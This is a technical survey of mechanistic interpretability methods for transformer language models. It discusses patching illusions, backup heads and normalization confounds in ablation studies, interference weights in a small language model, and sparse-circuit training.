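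In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions on 40 pairs of facts, such as the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum stand. Patching one landmark's value into the other's prompt often changed the answer to the first landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole block did almost nothing. They also proved that every such patch has an equivalent small edit to the block's output matrix. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

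### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They developed DAS and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. They also object that the test can reject the right answer. When they removed the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction in the toy network with a weight of 2 on $h_2$, only 20 percent of the direction's effect remained, although $h_3$ carries all the information.

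The objection to the test is correct. The same calculation leaves 40 percent for the misleading diagonal, so the test ranks the wrong direction above the right one. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1. This restores the full effect for both directions, so the test still can't distinguish them, though Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse. The 40 percent figure and the rescaling result are new calculations. The test does work if $h_1$ and $h_2$ stand for the neurons of an MLP block and $h_3$ for the stream that bypasses it. Removing the disconnected part of the diagonal then leaves $h_2$, and patching $h_2$ has no effect. The result therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the component.

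Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They count a direction that reverses 4.2 percent of preferences as a failure to find anything, and point out that a large relative change in the logit difference can leave the model's answer unchanged. The published version of the original study includes the reply that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so patching a single component would rarely reverse the answer. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither explains why a block with random weights should work better.

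The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training could have found a direction that only produces the other answer. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst when a search overfits a small dataset.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, their directions were 70 percent accurate in the stream and 4 percent accurate in the MLP block, close to the original results. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original study. A successful patch is not enough to show that the model uses the patched direction, whether the MLP direction is an illusion or the result of a failed search.

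*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often produce activations outside the model's natural range, and shows in constructed examples how these can activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts. Researchers then know which interventions succeed for the wrong reason and can test methods for detecting them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) observes that patching even the stream direction that passed the checks has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent). Part of that direction's effect may therefore also come from the training objective.

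### Do the reader's own weights solve the problem?

Using the reader's weights avoids the simplest form of the problem. Every singular direction with a singular value above zero can affect the head's score, so no such direction has a part that is disconnected from that head. ACC++ also removes only what a component wrote on the prompt. In the toy example, $h_2$ has nothing to remove and removing $h_1$ has no effect, so this approach would find only $h_3$.

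A weaker form of the problem can return if a search combines singular directions. Suppose a head reads one direction with strength 0.1 and another with strength 10. Two prompts differ by 2 along the first direction and not at all along the second, so the head's reading naturally differs by 0.2 between them. Patching along the diagonal between the two directions moves the stream by 1 along each and changes the reading by 0.1 + 10 = 10.1, about 50 times as much. ACC++ avoids this because it scores each direction separately, but DAS restricted to the same 64 directions would not.

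Removing a signal can also create an unnatural state. If a component writes nearly the same large amount along some direction on every prompt, setting that amount to zero may redirect the head's attention, and ACC++ would count the component as a cause even though it provides no information about the particular prompt. Averaging, as in Wang and colleagues' ablations, would avoid this, because subtracting only a signal's difference from its average over matched prompts leaves the constant part in place.

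## Removing two heads at once: backup heads and shared normalization

Removing one component at a time can't show whether its effect depends on another component being present. To test this, an experimenter has to remove the two separately and then together. A joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects doesn't prove that the components interact. The normalization step that rescales the residual stream before each component reads it can alone produce that difference, even when neither component affects the other.

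### What a joint ablation measures

Let $E(A)$ be the drop in the model's score, such as a logit difference, when the experimenter ablates component A, and let $E(A,B)$ be the drop after ablating both A and B. The interaction by ablation is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

It is also the amount by which B's effect grows once A is removed, because $E(A,B) - E(A)$ is B's effect in the model without A. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris describe a low-compute version for a whole set of heads, which compares the effect of ablating them all at once with the sum of their individual effects. A mismatch shows that some of the heads interact but not which ones, and a match could mean that several interactions cancel out.

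"Interact" has a broader meaning here than in the test for a direct interaction, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Does A affect B? | $E(A)$ | $E(B)$ | $E(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 1 to the score | No | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A later neuron adds 1 if A or B is active | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup: A adds 1, and B adds 1 only if A is missing | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
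| Eraser: A adds 1, and B adds −0.9 times A's output | Yes | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Relay: A adds 1, and B adds half of A's output | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The second and third rows have the same numbers, although B responds to A only in the third. The eraser also resembles a backup, because B's effect rises from −0.9 to 0 when there is nothing left to erase.

The scale of the score also affects whether two heads appear to interact. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers, and neither affects the other. Their interaction is zero on the logit scale. But removing one head lowers the probability of the right answer from 98 to 88 percent, and removing both lowers it to 50 percent. The joint drop is 48 points, while the separate drops add up to only 20, so each head looks like a backup for the other.

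Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula that explains these results. They apply it to one component and everything that bypasses it, but the same algebra works for two components that write vectors $a$ and $b$ to the stream and don't affect each other:

$$I(A,B) = -\,a^\top \bar{H}\, b$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how far the rest of the model is from linear, so the interaction is zero if everything after the two components is linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs to test circuit-finding methods. Success on such models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in a trained model.

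### The backup heads of GPT-2 Small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' removal of the three name movers, but with zero ablation. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

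Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is strong evidence that the change in the backup heads helps preserve the answer. But the backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed, so the result doesn't show that they contribute only after a failure.

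Single ablations therefore underestimate both groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large the error can be for head 9.9. They used pairs of prompts, one normal and one with three unrelated names. Replacing the head's output on the normal prompt with its output on the unrelated-names prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Putting its normal output into the unrelated-names run raised the logit difference by 2.58. Head 9.9 ranks twelfth among the model's 144 heads on the first test and first on the second.

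A head's effect can even change sign. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Together, the other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is present and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

The backup heads account for only part of the recovery. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of it to the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Like the eraser in the table, these heads have less to suppress when the name movers are gone.

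Some of the eight backup heads also don't behave as their name suggests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and changed head 11.2 from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues had labelled a head as a backup if its direct effect was above a threshold after the ablation, so a head could qualify even if its effect hadn't changed.

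Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the name movers within a run, because they are in layer 9 and none of the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) is in an earlier layer. If the measured importance of these two backups grows when the name movers are removed, the cause must be later in the model, and normalization is one candidate.

### Dividing by a shared length

The model divides the stream by its overall size before each attention step, each MLP block and the unembedding. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, while a common alternative, RMSNorm, omits this subtraction. With either method, each component's normalized contribution depends on all the others.

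Suppose the stream is a sum of components at right angles to each other, with a total squared length of 100. Component A supplies 36 of this, and component B writes a vector of length 3. The stream has length √100 = 10, so B's normalized contribution is 3/10 = 0.30. Removing A leaves a squared length of 64 and a length of 8, so B's normalized contribution rises 25 percent to 3/8 = 0.375, although B's output is the same.

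If the score is the normalized reading along B's direction, then $E(A)$ is −0.075, and $E(B)$ and $E(A,B)$ are both 0.30. The interaction is 0.075, which is positive, as it is for a backup head.

Removing a component doesn't always shrink the stream. If $x$ is the stream and $a$ is A's output, the squared length after the removal is

$$\|x-a\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot x + \|a\|^2$$

Removing A shortens the stream if $2\,a \cdot x > \|a\|^2$, which holds when A's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream or points in a similar direction. Removing a component that mostly cancels others lengthens the stream, so normalization shrinks every other contribution.

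Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in a logit when nothing else in the model responds. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

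The first term can be large because it applies to the entire logit. In the example, $S/S'$ is 10/8 = 1.25. If the logit is 1.0 and A supplies 0.1 of it, removing A changes the logit by 0.25 − 0.125 = +0.125, so the logit rises even though A supported the token. Even a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, which could offset most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5.

A common reference electrode causes a similar problem in EEG. An amplifier records the voltage difference between each scalp electrode and the reference, so any activity at the reference appears in every channel at once. This mixing is linear because it is a subtraction, so the lag-based measures reject it. Normalization divides by a quantity that changes from token to token, so methods that reject only linear mixing can miss its effects.

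For example, let B write either +3 or −3 at random, let a component C do the same independently, and let A be active on half of the tokens. The normalized contributions of B and C are uncorrelated because their signs are independent, so orthogonalizing one against the other changes nothing. But both contributions have size 0.30 when A is active and 0.375 when it isn't. Their sizes are therefore perfectly correlated, and an analyst who compared them would find coupling between two components that don't interact.

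### From the Hydra effect to standing opposition

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. Often, after an ablation, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer and late MLP blocks suppressed it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which is strong evidence against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout is necessary for backup behaviour.

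McGrath and colleagues held the final normalization factor fixed when calculating each layer's contribution, so the 70 percent doesn't include rescaling at the output. But later layers still normalized the altered stream before reading it, so some of their response could come from rescaling inside the model.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in the later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the contribution that had been removed.

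They estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on the 2 percent of tokens where that effect is largest. They also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and caution that it is only a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values. The clearest evidence comes from a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. That model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP block in parallel, so no component comes after this head. Removing it still produced self-repair, which only normalization could have caused.

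The rest of the compensation comes from later components. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often provided much of it. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons normally erase part of the head's output, so they erased less when the head was removed.

Ahmad and colleagues have since tested whether such components switch on or were opposing the signal all along. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's ability to judge statements true or false. They weakened this signal in steps and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the judgment. For 68 of them, the contribution changed along a roughly straight line; 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced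 it. The lines also predicted results at intermediate steps left out of the fit. A component that stays inactive until something fails would produce a flat line followed by a rise, so this is good evidence against switching on, at least for this task.

Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three neurons Ahmad and colleagues checked. A scaling factor is always positive, so it can't turn opposition into support, but one neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from −1.42 to +1.22 on true statements as they pushed the signal beyond its opposite value. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30 percent, because they replaced the signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which need not shorten the stream. They still recommend controlling for normalization when deleting a component.

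Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in ordinary runs. They also saw something like self-repair. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead of against it. But they found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so this effect can't be the general explanation for GPT-2's backup heads.

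### Freezing the normalization factor

The most direct control for rescaling is to run the ablated model with the normalization factors from the original run. In the worked example, B's contribution then stays at 3/10 after A is removed, and the false interaction disappears.

Gong and colleagues used this control on a method that ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time with ordinary normalization and 98 percent with frozen factors. With frozen factors, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Normalization made unrelated heads look a little like backups but did not create the main result. However, the ranking is not fully independent of how the backups were first identified, because Wang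 and colleagues had chosen them in a similar way, by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then mattered.

Freezing leaves the other nonlinear steps in place, including the softmax in attention, which also divides by a shared total. If a token loses attention, the others must gain some. Freezing also gives later components an input of unusual length. In the example, the stream after dividing by the old factor has length 0.8 instead of 1.

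Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model, which made the models' predictions slightly less accurate. In the resulting models, direct logit attribution gives a component's exact direct effect. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, did not become significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of its errors come from other nonlinear steps.

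### Changing the replacement value

A second control is to repeat the experiment with zero, mean and resampled ablation. Zero ablation tends to change the length of the stream most. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M shortened the stream on every token they examined, compared with 99 percent of tokens for mean ablation and 91 percent for resampling.

The replacement also determines how much of the signal is removed. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Zero is four times as far below neutral as 3 is, so zero ablation adds a strong "false" signal instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation works for this pair if the average is 4. But for another pair with values of 4.6 and 4.4, the neutral value is 4.5, and an average of 4 is five times as far below it as 4.4 is. Ahmad and colleagues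 make this argument in general terms and conclude that in all three methods the data, not the experimenter, sets the strength of the intervention.

In Gong and colleagues' ranking, the backups outranked other heads 94 to 97 percent of the time, whether the replacement values were zero, mean, resampled or random. This agreement makes it unlikely that one unnatural value produced the result, but it can't rule out a cause common to all four replacements, such as a later component that reads both heads.

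The researchers also tested whether the backups react to damage in general. They removed 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths, which disturbed the output about as much. The backups then outranked other heads only 40 percent of the time. Their growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the output is disturbed.

### Patching a single path

Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which avoids the problem of a shared later reader if the experimenter records B's own output. That output would change in the backup row of the table but not in the second row. The method covers only the chosen path, so it misses any influence A has on B through a component in between.

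Even this test doesn't separate an interaction from normalization, because B normalizes its input. Suppose B reads only what C writes, and A writes at right angles to everything else. Removing A from B's input raises B's normalized reading of C from 0.30 to 0.375, so B's output changes. This meets the definition of a direct interaction, although B reads nothing that A writes. Freezing B's normalization factor while patching the path removes this effect. Any change that remains must come from what A wrote.

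Freezing the factor is the right choice for finding out which components read A's message. But A really does weaken B's reading of C in the intact model, and some components may serve to weaken others' reading in this way. Baroni and Schaeffer found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons" are inactive in the versions without LayerNorm. If these neurons work by changing the norm of the residual stream, freezing the factor would hide their real effect.

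## A word completion that never occurs: interference weights in a small language model

A connection can pass the tests described so far and still be useless to the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an example in a small transformer they trained. The strongest direct connection from the current token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the connection changes the model's scores, so it isn't a measurement error. The connection exists because the model fits a very large number of connections into a few dimensions.

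### Why packing features also packs their connections

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition, the packing of more features than dimensions, in small networks. These squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here $b$ is a bias and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrix $W^\top W$ contains the virtual weights from each feature to each output. The networks used superposition only when the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs.

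For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the virtual weights are

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each feature has a weight of −0.5 to each of the other two, even if the three are unrelated in the data. This usually does no harm. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1 and no bias, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets both negative values to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each reduces the other's output to 0.5. When each feature is active independently on 1 percent of inputs, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with little added error.

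A cleverer arrangement can't remove the overlap. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between different directions is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

This gives 0.5 for the triangle and 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Connections between different features overlap in the same way. Suppose the model writes source feature $l$ along the direction $d_l$ and reads target feature $k$ along $r_k$, all of length 1. A weight matrix $M$ stores an intended connection of strength $m_{kl}$ between them, so $M = \sum_{k,l} m_{kl}\, r_k d_l^\top$. The virtual weight from source $j$ to target $i$ is then

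$$V_{ij} = r_i^\top M\, d_j = \sum_k \sum_l (r_i \cdot r_k)(d_l \cdot d_j)\, m_{kl}$$

The virtual weight would equal $m_{ij}$ if all the sources were at right angles to each other, and all the targets too. Otherwise, every intended connection also affects the virtual weights between other sources and targets. For example, if the only intended connection has strength 2, and another source and another target each overlap with its endpoints by 0.3, the virtual weight between those two is 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.18. Finding the exact features doesn't solve the problem, because their directions still overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, describes the same contamination of virtual weights.

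### Two definitions and two random seeds

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treated the earlier toy network as a circuit whose known purpose is to copy each feature to its own output. They trained it with 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 percent of inputs. They stopped training early because the resulting weights looked more like those of real language models. The 100 diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are the intended connections, and the other 9,900 entries are side effects.

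In a real model nobody knows the intended connections, so Olah and colleagues compare several definitions of interference. One defines it as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would have if the model had room for every feature. Under another, a virtual weight counts as interference if removing it lowers the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) or leaves it unchanged.

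These definitions can give different results. If a weight should be 1 but is only 0.8, comparing it with the ideal gives interference of −0.2, while the loss shows only that the connection is useful. The difference is sharper when features occur together. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strong, and the network stores each with length $1/\sqrt{2}$ along the same dimension, so all four virtual weights are 0.5. When both features have the value 1, each output receives 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. The weights between the two features are interference if the ideal circuit only copies each feature to its own output, but removing either weight would halve an output.

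Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and found it in networks trained on real text. The networks had to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and the directions for the months formed a circle. Constructive interference was more common in networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, because sharing directions lets a network use smaller weights. The loss-based definition seems preferable because it allows for overlap that isn't noise.

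Olah and colleagues also trained a second copy of the toy network from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight against the same weight in the original. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the intended weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. Comparing seeds is an attractive test because the circuit's purpose stays the same while the packing changes, but agreement between two models doesn't prove that a connection is useful. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small language models share some interference patterns, and that interventions based on these patterns also shift the behaviour of much larger Llama and Gemma models.

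In the simple toy network, a cutoff on weight size would remove most of the interference. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder test case, a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and randomly chosen intended connections. Its intended and interference weights overlap in size, as they appear to in language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a toy model of this kind to test a method for ranking weights. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so the interference weights were harmful as a group as well as individually.

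### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

Turner and colleagues looked for the same thing in a language model, a transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. Its single layer has four attention heads and an MLP block of 1,024 neurons. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices and the rescaling problems of larger models don't arise.

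The neurons in the MLP block respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the block with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. A transcoder is a wider network trained to predict the block's output from its input while keeping only a few of its features active at a time. The researchers added its prediction error back separately, so the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. They then multiplied out the matrices to get an explicit weight for every connection. The numbers in this table follow from the sizes of the matrices.

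| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to the next token's score | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Transcoder feature to the next token's score | 16.8 |
| Token or position moved by a head to the next token's score | 83.9 |
| Token or position moved by a head to a transcoder feature | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions to a head's attention score | 104.9 |

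The total is about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters, so training can't adjust them independently. The 16.8 million direct weights from one token to another come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries. Lowering the weight from "IN" to "utions" requires changing the vector for one of these tokens, which changes thousands of other weights. This could explain why a harmful connection remains after training.

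The researchers found the connection while studying how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After "IN", the right token is "E". The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". No path ranks "E" first, but it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

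### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The vector $a$ lists how much the weight contributes to each token's logit, $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text, here about 537 million tokens. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the softmax. The result estimates how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without it.

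If the weight affects only the logit of token $j$, and its source has activity $s$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

A large weight therefore has almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token. Suppose a weight of 2 points to a token with a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 0.5 points to a token with a probability of 0.3. When their source is active with strength 1, the effects are 0.000002 and 0.026, so the smaller weight has about 13,000 times the effect.

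Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight that affects only token $j$'s logit,

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next, and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. With a positive weight, the first term is the benefit of removing it when another token comes next, and the second is the cost when $j$ comes next. Suppose a weight of 1 raises a token's probability from 8.4 to 20 percent. The first term is −0.135, so the weight is helpful if the token actually follows in more than 13.5 percent of cases and harmful otherwise.

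For "utions" after "IN", the second term is always zero, so any positive weight is harmful. The harm here is slight because the other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Both scores come from removing weights in the expanded model. No single edit to the original parameters would have the same effect, but an experimenter could reproduce the removal by subtracting the weight from the "utions" logit whenever the current token is "IN".

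### Where large weights mislead

The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide and sometimes a poor one, as four of the researchers' examples show:

| Token or feature | Largest virtual weights | Most effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| "IN", outgoing | "utions" first | Upper-case endings, with "T" first and "E" second |
| Feature for Chinese text, outgoing | Chinese punctuation and parts of characters | Much the same |
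| Feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, outgoing | Arabic-script tokens | Mostly helpful tokens, with some harmful ones among them |
| Feature for line breaks in computer code, incoming | Positions in the text | Negative weights from whitespace tokens and a weak positive weight from the line break |

The line-break feature shows why an analyst can't read a circuit off the largest weights. Position affects this feature both directly and through attention, but the two inputs nearly cancel, with a slope of −0.993 between them, so together they act as a roughly constant bias. The important effects are that the surrounding code activates the feature through attention and that negative direct weights keep it off at most whitespace tokens. The line-break token has a weak positive weight, so the feature can activate there.

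Turner and colleagues then sampled 1,111 weights from all six families and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle of the effectiveness range, some weights were helpful and others harmful, but at the top all were helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Very high effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but moderate effectiveness does not show whether it is.

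The structural connectivity of heads adds up everything one head could pass to another, so it includes all these weights regardless of their effect. This may be part of why it predicted the heads' activity so poorly.

### How many connections are left

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a circuit small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token. Removing 45 percent of the weights raised it by about 0.0001 nats, 70 percent by about 0.01 and 85 percent by 0.07. A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 1 percent on average. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more.

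But 15 percent of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. At 1 percent, which leaves roughly as many weights as the original has parameters, the model performed much worse.

A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness and another 12.7 percent had no effect. The 47.6 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the averages are close to zero and noise alone would make about half of them positive. But when Turner and colleagues counted only the weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful.

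The useful effects are concentrated in far fewer weights than these counts suggest. In the sample, the helpful weights together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.4 percent of all weights would preserve 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 percent would preserve 99 percent. These estimates add up effects measured one weight at a time, so removing many weights together could do more damage.

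Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. A model can need many connections between individual tokens but few between groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech. This is plausible, but they have not found such units. Their results also come from one small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, so the proportions may differ in larger models.

### Single prompts and coactivation

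An earlier way around interference was to study one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which show how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors and add back the transcoder's errors. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

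$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on that prompt. If the source is inactive, the edge is zero however large the weight is.

In one example, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to the answer. Interference between two active features can still appear as an edge, which is correct because it affected the output on this prompt. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

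The graphs don't explain why the heads attend where they do. The transcoder may also reach the right output by different steps than the model uses. Olah (2025) describes this problem in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it on a small logical task with a known solution, where the transcoders turned a circuit of several steps into a sum of single-step circuits.

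To describe connections across all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Their preferred version is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the source and $j$ the target. If the two are never active together, the score is zero. This removed many unrelated connections from a feature that promotes the names of games. The need for such a filter was clear from the researchers' 18-layer model, where many of the very largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

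But coactivation brings back the problem of common input. Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.5, and its source is active with strength 1 on 1 percent of the tokens where its target is active. Its score is 0.005. Another connection has a weight of 0.01, but its source is active with strength 1 on every token where its target is active, because both features respond to the same words. Its score is 0.01, which is twice as high even though its weight is 50 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found very small weights with high scores. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result depends on the text used to measure coactivation and so no longer describes the weights alone.

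TWERA also misses inhibition when a strong negative weight always keeps its target inactive, because the two features are never active together and the score is zero. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target would have done without the weight. They found that their effectiveness score otherwise gives results similar to the earlier scores, so its main advantage is that it measures an effect on the output.

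### Training with fewer weights

Training can also discourage unwanted connections from the start. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* adds a learned mask that switches off most of the virtual weights between transcoder features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the transformer itself sparse by setting all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the stream, which leaves fewer routes for accidental connections.

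Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it, holding all other units at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head finds the quote and copies its type to the end.

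The researchers also traced how a model counts nested lists. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The prediction held, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than the circuit's small size.

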